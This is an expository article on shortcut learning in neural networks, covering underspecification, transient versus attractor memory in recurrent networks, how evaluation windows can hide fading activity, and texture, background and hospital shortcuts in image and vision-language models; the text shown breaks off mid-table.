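# Shortcut learning in neural networks, and how the choice of evaluation window hides or reveals it

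## What a shortcut is and what an evaluation window measures

In shortcut learning, a neural network solves a task by a rule that its designers did not intend, and the rule scores well on the usual test but fails once conditions change. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a network may identify an animal by the texture of its coat or the grass behind it. Shortcuts also occur in networks that run over time. Designers may want such a network to hold a piece of information in a lasting internal state, but end up with one that responds only briefly to the input. If they measure the output soon after the input, the two can score alike. The choice of which moments of a trial count towards the score can therefore determine whether anyone notices the shortcut, though methods sections often describe it in a single line.

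### Loss, training and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and outputs numbers, such as a score for "cow" and a score for "sheep". It is trained on examples for which people already have the right answers, called targets. The *training loss* is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets, often the average squared difference. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. The loss depends only on the outputs, unless the designers add a term for something else, such as the size of the weights. Without such a term, two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

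A network could reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so engineers detect memorisation with a *test set* of examples held back from training. They usually split the data at random, so the two sets have the same statistical patterns. If a rule works because of some peculiarity of the whole collection, it will also work on the test set, and the test won't expose the rule's dependence on that peculiarity.

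### Many rules, one loss

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a small set of images, each containing either a star or a moon. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. At least three rules therefore give the right answer every time: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by position. A random test set from the same collection can't show which rule a network uses. They trained a simple three-layer network on the images, and it learned to go by position. When they moved the shapes to other places, its accuracy fell to chance.

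A *shortcut* is a rule that achieves a low training loss and passes the usual test, but differs from the intended mechanism and fails when conditions change. The *intended mechanism* is the internal computation that the designers want the network to use, as distinct from the outputs they check. A rule that fails the usual test is overfitting, while one that differs from the intended mechanism but never fails is just another solution. The definition depends on what people want, as Geirhos and colleagues concede. Nothing in the star images makes shape the correct rule, and someone who wanted a position detector would call the same network a success.

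The more general name for this situation is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any training procedure that could return many different predictors with about the same loss. Incidental choices, such as the random starting weights, then determine which predictor it returns. One of the paper's cases uses 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Each model uses a different selection from clusters of variants that nearly always occur together, so the selection hardly affected accuracy within the British population that supplied the training data. On other people in the same database, the models' accuracy varied far more widely, and a model's rank in the British group was a poor guide to its rank outside it (the rank correlation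 was 0.135).

### A definition by conditional independence

Can one say all this without mentioning anybody's intentions? *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. A clean candidate comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part and impose two conditions:

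- in training, P(label | core, spurious) ≠ P(label | core)
- in deployment, P(label | core, spurious) = P(label | core)

During training, the spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, but in deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning means the predictor relies on the spurious feature.

They apply the definition to predicting which of two search algorithms will do better at finding a mathematical function's lowest point, based on measurements of the function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values while preserving their order doesn't change how the algorithms behave. A predictor that used all the standard measurements scored an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test functions (R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average), but only 0.23 on stretched functions. A predictor restricted to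 measurements that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. Some of the first predictor's 0.85 therefore came from information that doesn't affect either algorithm.

The conditional-independence definition excludes some shortcuts. In the stars-and-moons example, shape completely determines the label in the training set, so position adds nothing once the shape is given, and the first condition fails. Position is therefore not a spurious feature by this definition, even though the network used it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between structural and underspecified failures. In a structural failure, the best possible score on the training data requires the unwanted cue. They mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous; the ink may have carried information from the doctors' examination that was nowhere else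 in the picture. The definition covers this case. In an underspecified failure, such as the stars and moons, the wanted cue would have been enough, but the training data don't rule out the alternatives.

Defining a shortcut as reliance on a spurious part of the input is even harder for processes that unfold in time. The definition needs an input that divides into a part to use and a part to ignore, as a photograph divides into an animal and its background. A memory network may receive only a single pulse. The good and bad solutions both depend on the whole pulse and differ only in what happens to it inside the network afterwards, so no part of the input can be labeled spurious.

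The same goes for some tasks on sequences. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, train networks on number sequences where, for example, each number is the sum of the three before it (keeping only the remainder after division by 127). Subtracting this rule at one position from the same rule at the next shows that each number is also twice the one before it, minus the one four places back. This second rule holds from the fifth number on, and a network can follow it without using any irrelevant features. However, the rule can't produce the fourth number, because there is nothing four places back.

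So the looser definition is better for networks that run over time, because many computations can have the same loss and differ only in what the loss did not cover.

### States, transients and attractors

A *recurrent network* is a network whose state at each step depends on its own state at the step before, as well as on any input that arrives. The state is just the list of its units' activities at that moment. A typical version, which Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) use in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, is, without its noise term,

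τ dr/dt = −r + tanh(Wr + Vu + b)

Here r is the state, u the input, V the input weights, and b a constant. The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, which feed the network's activity back into itself. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The term −r makes activity fade at a speed set by the time constant τ, unless something replaces it.

A *transient* is activity that an input sets off and that changes or dies away once the input stops. An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, to which a network's activity returns after a small disturbance. In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2021) define it more precisely as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. It may be a single resting point, a continuous ring of points, or a loop that the activity repeats indefinitely (a limit cycle). In the cases that matter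 for memory, positive feedback sustains the attractor by being strong enough to offset the decay of activity. Zero activity can also be an attractor, but a network that always returns to it retains nothing, so Khona and Fiete call only the other attractors "non-trivial".

We can find out which of these a network has by stopping the input and watching what the network does next. The *free run* is the part of a trial in which the network runs on its own state with no input driving it. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a network that produces four rhythms and switches between them when it receives a brief pulse. For two of the rhythms, the researchers let the network run freely from the relevant state, and it reproduced the rhythm. The pulse's effect outlasted the pulse, so a short input is not evidence of a short-lived response.

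Whether a departure from the expected dynamics counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted and on whether it breaks, so a transient is not automatically a shortcut. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, studied memory networks with attractors and unconstrained connections. These networks retained a cue best when their activity started far from its eventual resting pattern and changed a good deal on the way there. Forcing the activity to start close to the resting pattern made the memory worse. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that networks penalised for resembling the standard solution to a running-sum task found one based on oscillations.

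How little a score at one moment pins down becomes clear from a calculation by Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*. Their network, which is linear (no tanh), receives a pulse of some size and has to output that size after a *delay*, the time between an input and the moment its effect on the output is required. The output at every other moment is free. With input weights b, output weights c and a delay of τ, the whole task reduces to a single equation:

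c · e^((W − I)τ) b = 1

The exponential describes how the network transforms its activity over the delay, and the equation requires the pulse to come out at the size it went in. A network of 100 units has 10,200 weights, so it can satisfy the equation in many ways. At one extreme, a single pattern of activity fades very slowly. At the other, the activity is transient: the pulse passes down a chain of patterns, grows as it goes, peaks around the moment of readout and vanishes. Plain gradient descent from small starting weights finds the slow, persistent pattern here, so training does not always produce the transient solution.

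In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) ran the experiment with a network of two neurons and four weights, about the smallest that could show the effect. The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10, and the loss is its squared distance from that target then. They trained 10,000 copies from random starting weights. Some settled at a stable point near the target, some entered a loop that kept passing near it, and in others the activity grew, passed through the target at time 10 and then decayed to zero. The loss could be equally low for all three.

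### Evaluation windows

The *evaluation window* is the set of time steps, or positions in a sequence, that count towards the score. In practice, each step t has a multiplier m(t), and the score is the average of m(t) × e(t), where e(t) is the squared error at that step. A multiplier of zero removes the step from the score. Designers may use one window in the training loss and another to test the finished network.

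The *horizon* is the number of steps that a trial or forecast lasts. An evaluation window can cover only part of it. *Late-window scoring* counts only the last part of a trial, after the input's direct effect should have faded. *Onset exclusion* does not score the first k steps after an input or transition.

Excluding the onset is common, usually for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, left the first 200 milliseconds after the stimulus out of the loss so that a network would not be penalized for taking time to decide. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* uses a 100-millisecond "grace period" with a multiplier of zero at the start of the context and response periods, then a multiplier of 5 for the rest of the response. While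 these two exclusions allow for a slow start, Brownell (2026), in *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks*, drops the first eight steps after a transition so that a network gets no credit for an initial burst that fades.

A window can also be too early to contain the information that matters. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic and fit the standard model to only its first weeks. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.25 a day and fit the early curve equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 15% of the population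 will be infected at the peak, and the second about 53%. In the example D'Amour and colleagues plot, the predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

### Two units and four windows

In a simple example, a unit must remember that a pulse arrived. It receives a pulse of size 1 at step 0 and no input after that, so every later step is free run. The designers want the unit to hold a lasting internal state, and they count a trial as passed if the unit's mean activity in the evaluation window exceeds 0.1.

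Unit A starts at 1 and keeps 95% of its activity at each step, so its activity at step t is 0.95^t. This activity is a pure transient that decays to zero, the unit's only attractor. Unit B follows x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), which is the recurrent equation above with one unit, a weight of 2, no constant, and a time step of τ. Its activity goes from 1 to 0.964, then 0.959, and settles at an attractor near 0.96, where doubling the activity and applying tanh gives back the same value.

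The mean activity of unit A from step a to step b is 19 × (0.95^(a−1) − 0.95^b) / (b − a + 1). The lengths of the windows below come from Brownell's experiments.

| Evaluation window | Unit A, mean | Unit B, mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–40 (short horizon) | 0.41 | 0.96 | both pass |
| Steps 1–120 (long horizon) | 0.16 | 0.96 | both pass |
| Steps 9–120 (long horizon, onset exclusion) | 0.11 | 0.96 | both pass |
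| Steps 91–120 (late-window scoring) | 0.005 | 0.96 | only B passes |

Unit A drops below 0.1 at step 45 and stays there, so it spends 76 steps of the 120-step trial below the level that is supposed to indicate a memory. It still passes because the test averages activity over the whole trial, and the first 44 steps supply nine-tenths of the total. Lengthening the trial lowers the mean so slowly that unit A would not fail until the trial reached 190 steps.

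Leaving out the first eight steps is not enough either, because the unit's activity is still 0.63 at step 9. If the first eleven were left out, the unit would narrowly fail the test, but a designer who did not already know the rate of decay would have no reason to choose eleven over eight. Brownell reports that in trained networks, too, going from 40 to 120 steps is insufficient without late-window scoring. Averaging is one simple possible reason.

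Raising the threshold does not reliably catch fading activity. With a threshold of 0.5, unit A fails in all four windows, but a slower unit that keeps 99% of its activity at each step still passes over steps 1–40, with a mean of 0.82. At the original threshold of 0.1, the slower unit also passes the late window, with a mean of 0.35, and it stays above 0.1 on every step until step 230, even though its activity is decaying toward zero. Whether a window is late enough depends on how fast the activity fades. On a 40-step trial, even unit A passes the 0.1 threshold in a window made up of the last ten steps, with a mean of 0.16.

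A disturbance distinguishes the units without a longer trial. When their activity is halved at step 60, unit B is back at 0.96 four steps later, while unit A falls from 0.55 to 0.27 and keeps fading. But unit B has a limit that none of the four windows would reveal. A pulse of 0.3 also takes it to 0.96, so its lasting state records that a pulse came but not how large it was. Unit A's activity stays proportional to the pulse for as long as it can be measured. If the designers had wanted to record the size of the pulse, unit B would have had the wrong mechanism and still passed every test in the table.

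## Image classifiers that rely on texture, background or hospital

Researchers knew individual cases of shortcut learning long before they had a common name for them. Psychologists who study animals call it unintended cue learning. Machine learning researchers wrote about dataset bias, or about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. Geirhos and colleagues gathered these under one term in their 2020 survey. In one of its first examples, rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in wall colour, despite having only crude colour vision, were smelling the paint. They lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The survey's source is a conversation in the early 1990s, which Nicholas Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

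The survey sorts decision rules into nested groups. The widest group contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer star whenever there is a white pixel", which labels every moon a star. To belong to each narrower group, a rule must also work on another set of images, first the training images, then new images from the same source, and finally images changed in ways that shouldn't matter. Shortcuts work on the first two sets but fail on the third.

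Geirhos and colleagues want this changed test to differ clearly from the training data, have a definite right answer, and be hard for most current models. However, if researchers keep only the tests that models fail, they can use the results to show that shortcuts exist but not how common they are.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Most of the evidence on images comes from convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. For years the usual account was that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether surface texture mattered more than shape.

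Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test can't show whether a network relies on shape or texture. ImageNet is the standard collection of photographs, with 1,000 categories, and both its training and its test pictures show cats with the shape and fur of a cat, so a network can use either cue and be right. Fine detail alone is often enough. A network that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and can't relate one patch to another, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the test photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a normal network of similar design.

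The researchers separated the cues with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, across 16 categories. All four networks in the experiment had classified every source picture correctly, so none could fail simply because it could not classify the original object or texture. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category, with instructions that favoured neither cue.

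Among answers that matched one of the two cues, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and between 17.2% and 42.9% for each of the other three networks. The researchers noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

They then repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed shape in 81% of its matching answers, up from 22%. The architecture was the same, so it can't have been what forced the original network to follow texture. The photographs had made texture good enough. (How well a cue predicts the label is only part of the explanation, since how easily a network can extract it matters too.)

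### Animals in front of a new camera

The best-known example of a background shortcut comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports how a commercial tagging service labelled three photographs. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Three photographs are weak evidence, but the paper's main experiment is much larger.

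"Recognition in Terra Incognita" uses pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and are triggered by heat or movement, so the background at each site hardly changes. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a network to name the animals at ten of these sites, using pictures from even-numbered days. The ordinary test used pictures from the same ten sites on odd-numbered days. They alternated the days because a split at a single date would have introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife. With this split, the same rocks and bushes appear in training and test, and since each site has its own mix of species, recognising the site gives a clue to the animal.

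The changed test covered nine sites that the network had never seen, and the error rate rose from 19.06% to 41.04%. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so a surplus of rare animals at the new sites probably doesn't explain the rise.

The experiment is better evidence that the network depended on the site than that it depended on the background. When the researchers trained and tested on cropped animals, the network made far fewer mistakes overall, but its error still rose from 8.14% at the old sites to 19.56% at the new ones. This relative increase was larger than with the uncropped images (140% compared with 115%), whereas cropping should have closed the gap if the background were the whole problem. The crops still contain a little background, and a new site also changes the lighting, the type of camera and the camera angle.

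Training on more images from the old sites hardly improved accuracy at new sites. The network correctly classified 83.0% of the cropped animals at new sites when trained on half of the available images, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Detection worsened less than classification at new sites. For networks that only had to draw a box around the animal in a single image, the error rose by about 30%.

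### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software labeled the scans using radiologists' reports, marking 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH scans. The researchers could work out how well the unwanted cue, the hospital, predicted these labels by itself.

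The ordinary test contained new patients from the same two institutions. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931, but a rule that ignores the X-ray and rates every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan scored 0.861. The rule does well because about nine in ten of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH.

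On scans from a third institution, Indiana University, the network's score fell to 0.815, an imprecise estimate because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). The network's scores within its own hospitals are quoted less often but are more telling. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, no better than in Indiana, so much of the 0.931 must have come from pairs with one scan from each hospital. Anyone with the original test set could have found this by splitting it by hospital.

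This evidence doesn't quite prove that the network used the hospital as a cue. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five artificial sets of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital, and trained a new network on each set. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the proportion of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
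|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on the ordinary test. When the training hospitals had equal disease rates, the gap between scores on the ordinary test and in Indiana vanished. Scores in Indiana also seem to fall as the difference in rates grows, but their confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so this drop is less certain than the inflation on the ordinary test.

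A separate network, trained to identify which hospital a scan came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because when NIH scans were divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

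Using scans from only one hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

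Testing a network at a new hospital would not expose a shortcut that also works there. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. The tube shows up on the X-ray, so a network could learn to detect tubes instead of collapsed lungs. It would do well wherever doctors use the same treatment, but it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

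### Preference and reliance

Researchers have re-examined the texture result more thoroughly than the others. A network that labels a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant" is following texture over shape when the two conflict. In ordinary photographs they agree, and the experiment doesn't measure how much worse the network would do on a normal cat if the fur were hard to see. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, arguing that a forced choice measures preference, and that a network may prefer a cue because it is conspicuous, without depending on it.

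The style-transfer images have also been criticised because the texture covers the background as well as the object, and so takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Style transfer also carries over colour and pieces of outline with the texture. The human participants chose their answers from buttons showing silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy the object's overall outline, then used a 6 by 6 grid to break up its parts too. A smoothing filter reduced texture while preserving edges, and converting to greyscale removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model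 trained to match pictures with captions.

| | Outline broken up | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 kept only 27.6% of its accuracy when small pieces of the images were shuffled, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the texture claim. Shuffling small pieces preserves texture, so a network that only counted patches of texture should still have classified the images well. The same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy with the modern training recipe, so the network's design doesn't determine this weakness, just as it didn't determine the preference for texture.

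But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues claimed in 2018 that texture matters more to these networks than *global* shape. In the table, smoothing the texture reduces the basic ResNet-50's performance slightly more than breaking up the outline does. The big loss comes from disrupting intermediate structure, such as an ear or a wheel. Burgert and colleagues count this as local shape, whereas Geirhos and colleagues allowed small shapes to be part of a texture, and some of their texture pictures consisted of many copies of one object, such as rows of bottles.

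The two treatments also differed in strength. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, so it's not surprising that the shuffle did more damage. They acknowledge that their methods reduce a feature rather than eliminate it, and that shuffling adds block-like artefacts, which might themselves confuse a network.

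This last problem is why the 2018 experiment forced a choice between two cues. The researchers had first tried removing cues by showing silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but nobody could tell whether this was because the texture was gone or because the pictures were unlike any in the training data. Combining two cues in one fairly natural image was meant to avoid this ambiguity. That is a decent reply to the objection, but it defends only the method, not the conclusion people drew from it.

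Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They had a range of CNNs classify the 2018 images, choosing from all the ImageNet labels rather than only the 16 categories. On average the networks named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so any ratio of the two leaves out most of the answers. A ratio is also the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%. People often disagreed about what the textures were, with agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

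Kim and colleagues therefore made a new set of 6,000 images from 20 categories. People recognise half of these categories mainly by shape (an hourglass, for example) and half mainly by texture (brain coral). The images isolate each cue as far as possible, and sensitivity to a cue is scored by how high the model ranks the correct label among all the labels. The researchers report the sensitivity to each cue as well as the ratio between the two. Texture made up 0.77 of ResNet-50's preference on the old images but 0.49, or essentially no preference, on the new ones.

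Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately also corrects a misleading result. Training a network to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to its input seemed to give it a strong preference for shape on the 2018 images, but on the new images it had not become more sensitive to either cue.

Kim and colleagues picked categories that a single cue can identify, so the 0.49 applies more to hourglasses and corals than to cats, which have both a distinctive shape and distinctive fur. The figure also measures only which cues a network *can* use when it gets them in isolation. None of the three methods directly measures which cues it does use on an ordinary photograph, where all the cues are present and agree.

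The original finding has held up for images whose texture and shape conflict. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on a new set of conflict images made from a smaller version of ImageNet. Standard networks still mostly followed texture, while networks whose training included language followed shape more often. The stronger claim, that CNNs recognise everyday objects chiefly by texture, looks wrong on current evidence. Texture can also be a useful cue. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images depended on texture more than networks for everyday photographs did, and designers may want a network to use texture to tell a field from a residential area.

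### Models that combine vision and language

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the 2018 conflict images to large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Of the answers that matched either shape or texture, between 52.9% and 73.8% followed shape, depending on the model, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. Rewording the question could move a single model's shape share anywhere from 49% to 72% with little effect on its accuracy. Since only the wording changed, the model's preference was partly a product of the question, which supports the distinction that Burgert and colleagues draw between preference and reliance.

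These models can also take a shortcut by answering from what a thing usually looks like instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on familiar subjects such as animals, logos and flags. On unaltered pictures, all five identified and counted everything correctly. After small changes, such as adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, average accuracy on the counting questions fell to 17.05%, and for mammals with an extra leg it was 2.5%. About three-quarters of all the answers would have been right for the normal version, whereas poor counting alone would have produced a scatter of wrong numbers. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background helped to trigger the usual answer.

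Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly for misleading associations in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* and collected 124 of them, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene that leads a model to answer "rainy". OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly, but 50.0% of those on synthetic images with a misleading feature. On the original photographs it scored 29.0%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The low scores are partly a result of selection, because the photographs came from questions that another model, GPT-4o, had got wrong, and the researchers kept only associations that had lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

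A training experiment in the same paper avoids some of this difficulty. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on synthetic examples of some of the associations and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. They take this to mean that part of the model's ordinary score had come from the shortcuts.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a parallel to the pneumonia detector, using 175 multiple-choice medical questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the image and 37.7% without it, where guessing would give 20%. Memory may explain some of its correct answers without the image, since many such questions are public. Replacing the four wrong options with irrelevant ones lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the image to 20% and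 raised its accuracy with the image to 90.9%, so the familiar set of options had evidently served as a clue. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images, mostly because it declined to answer, which is arguably the best response when the image is missing.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages don't show how often current models fail. The design of the tests is still relevant, because a question that a model can answer without the picture can't show whether the model used the picture, however good the model is.

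In all these cases, the experimenters exposed the shortcut by changing the images they showed the network. A classifier gives one answer per image, so there is no evaluation window to choose, and whether a test reveals the shortcut depends on which images it contains. The pooled X-ray score is the closest parallel to a badly chosen window, because it mixed easy comparisons between hospitals with hard ones within them. An average over 120 steps can similarly mix a strong early response with a long period of almost no response. But the experimenters addressed the X-ray problem by sorting the scans by hospital, not by reading the output at a different time.

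## A network that learns to count by a brief pulse

Brownell, the source of the window lengths in the two-unit example, trained small networks to go from one digit to the next and scored them over short and long trials. Brownell concludes that networks scored on short trials learned to activate the right digit briefly but could not hold it. The warning about short windows is sound, but the broader claim that training produces such shortcuts by default has much weaker support.

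### Bumps of activity

The networks in the study are continuous attractor networks. The resting states of such a network form an unbroken line, ring or sheet, so the network can store a quantity such as an angle by resting at the corresponding point. In the ring version, each neuron excites its neighbours, and all the neurons share inhibition that stops the activity from spreading. This produces a *bump*, a single patch of active neurons that sustain each other's activity without input. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit for these models, depicts the energy of a ring of 512 units as a circular valley, and the bump can rest anywhere along the bottom.

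Fruit flies have a circuit of this kind. Their compass neurons sit in a physical ring, and a bump of activity on the ring follows the direction of the fly's head and persists in darkness (Vafidis, Owald and colleagues, 2022, *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models*).

A bump that can rest anywhere can also drift, because nothing pulls it back along the valley. If a network needs only a few values, its designers can add a small dip for each one. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, describe such a ring by an equation which, without its term for neural fatigue, is

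τ ∂U/∂t = −U + ρ J∗r + ε cos(pθ) + I

Here U is the input to the neurons at angle θ, r is their firing rate, ρ is the density of neurons, and I is the external input. The term J∗r adds up the firing of the other neurons, giving more weight to nearby ones. Inhibition comes from the formula for r, which divides each neuron's firing by a measure of the total activity. The cosine has p peaks around the circle, which give the bump p resting places, or wells. At the strongest noise in one set of simulations, bumps with wells never slipped in 32,000 steps, while bumps without them slipped in 12% of steps.

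A ring with ten wells can count modulo 10, returning to 0 after 9. In He and Wu's model, a pulse of input pushes the bump exactly one well further, a turn of 36 degrees, and the bump stays there when the pulse ends. They built this memory by hand, so it isn't evidence that training would find it, but it illustrates the intended mechanism in a counting network, where a brief input also leaves a lasting state.

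In most models of this type, a dedicated signal provides the push. In a compass model, that signal is how fast the animal is turning. Brownell left that signal out to see whether a network could learn to produce the push from training alone.

### Ten digits on a ring and on a snake

Brownell used two layouts, a ring and a "snake". The ring closes on itself, so 9 lies next to 0. The snake is a line folded back and forth across a flat sheet. Neighbours along the line remain neighbours on the sheet, but going from 9 to 0 means crossing from one end of the line to the other.

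Training has up to three phases. In Phase A, the network learns a bump for each of the ten digits, until a readout identifies all of them correctly. The activity pattern for each digit becomes its prototype for comparison with later activity. In Phase B, which is optional, the network practises moving through the digits in counting order. In Phase C, the network starts at a digit x and has to move to x + 1 (modulo 10), then hold that digit during a free run.

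The network must move to 4 if it starts at 3, but stay at 3 if it has just arrived there from 2. No network could do both if its next state depended only on the position of the bump, so something else must differ between the two situations. In Brownell's account, learned connections bias the activity towards the next digit, and the network must hold the result after an external drive has subsided. The paper gives no equation for the drive or the learned bias.

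Some of the networks also have a gating controller, loosely based on the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in selecting actions. It can delay or block a transition to give the network more time to settle, but it doesn't change the stored digits. The standard controller allows transitions immediately.

### The short and long regimes

Brownell compares two sets of conditions.

| Setting | Short regime | Long regime |
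|---|---|---|
| Transition period | 40 steps | 120 steps |
| Free-run tail after it | 10 steps | 30 steps |
| Part of the trial that counts | mean over the trial | late part only |
| Onset exclusion | no | first 8 steps |
| Brief pulses | allowed | disallowed |
| Extra credit for sustained activity | no | yes |

An automated search picks each network's settings, such as inhibition strength, firing threshold, the leak rate of activity and the learning rate for transitions. It runs separately for each layout and regime, and it penalises candidates whose activity collapses or falls silent. Where needed, it also requires a network to learn and be scored in the same window, so that nobody can train a network on an easy window and report its results on a hard one.

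The tail makes up a fifth of the trial in both regimes, 10 steps out of 50 and 30 out of 150, so an average over the whole trial would give the free run the same weight in both. That could be why lengthening the trial isn't enough by itself, though the paper reports no network with both the long horizon and the whole-trial average.

These are the accuracies on the successor task, where guessing would give 0.1:

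| Layout | Controller | Counting phase | Short regime | Long regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | standard | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ring | standard | no | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Snake | standard | yes | 1.000 | 0.880 |
| Snake | standard | no | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| Ring | gated | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ring | gated | no | 1.000 | 0.365 |
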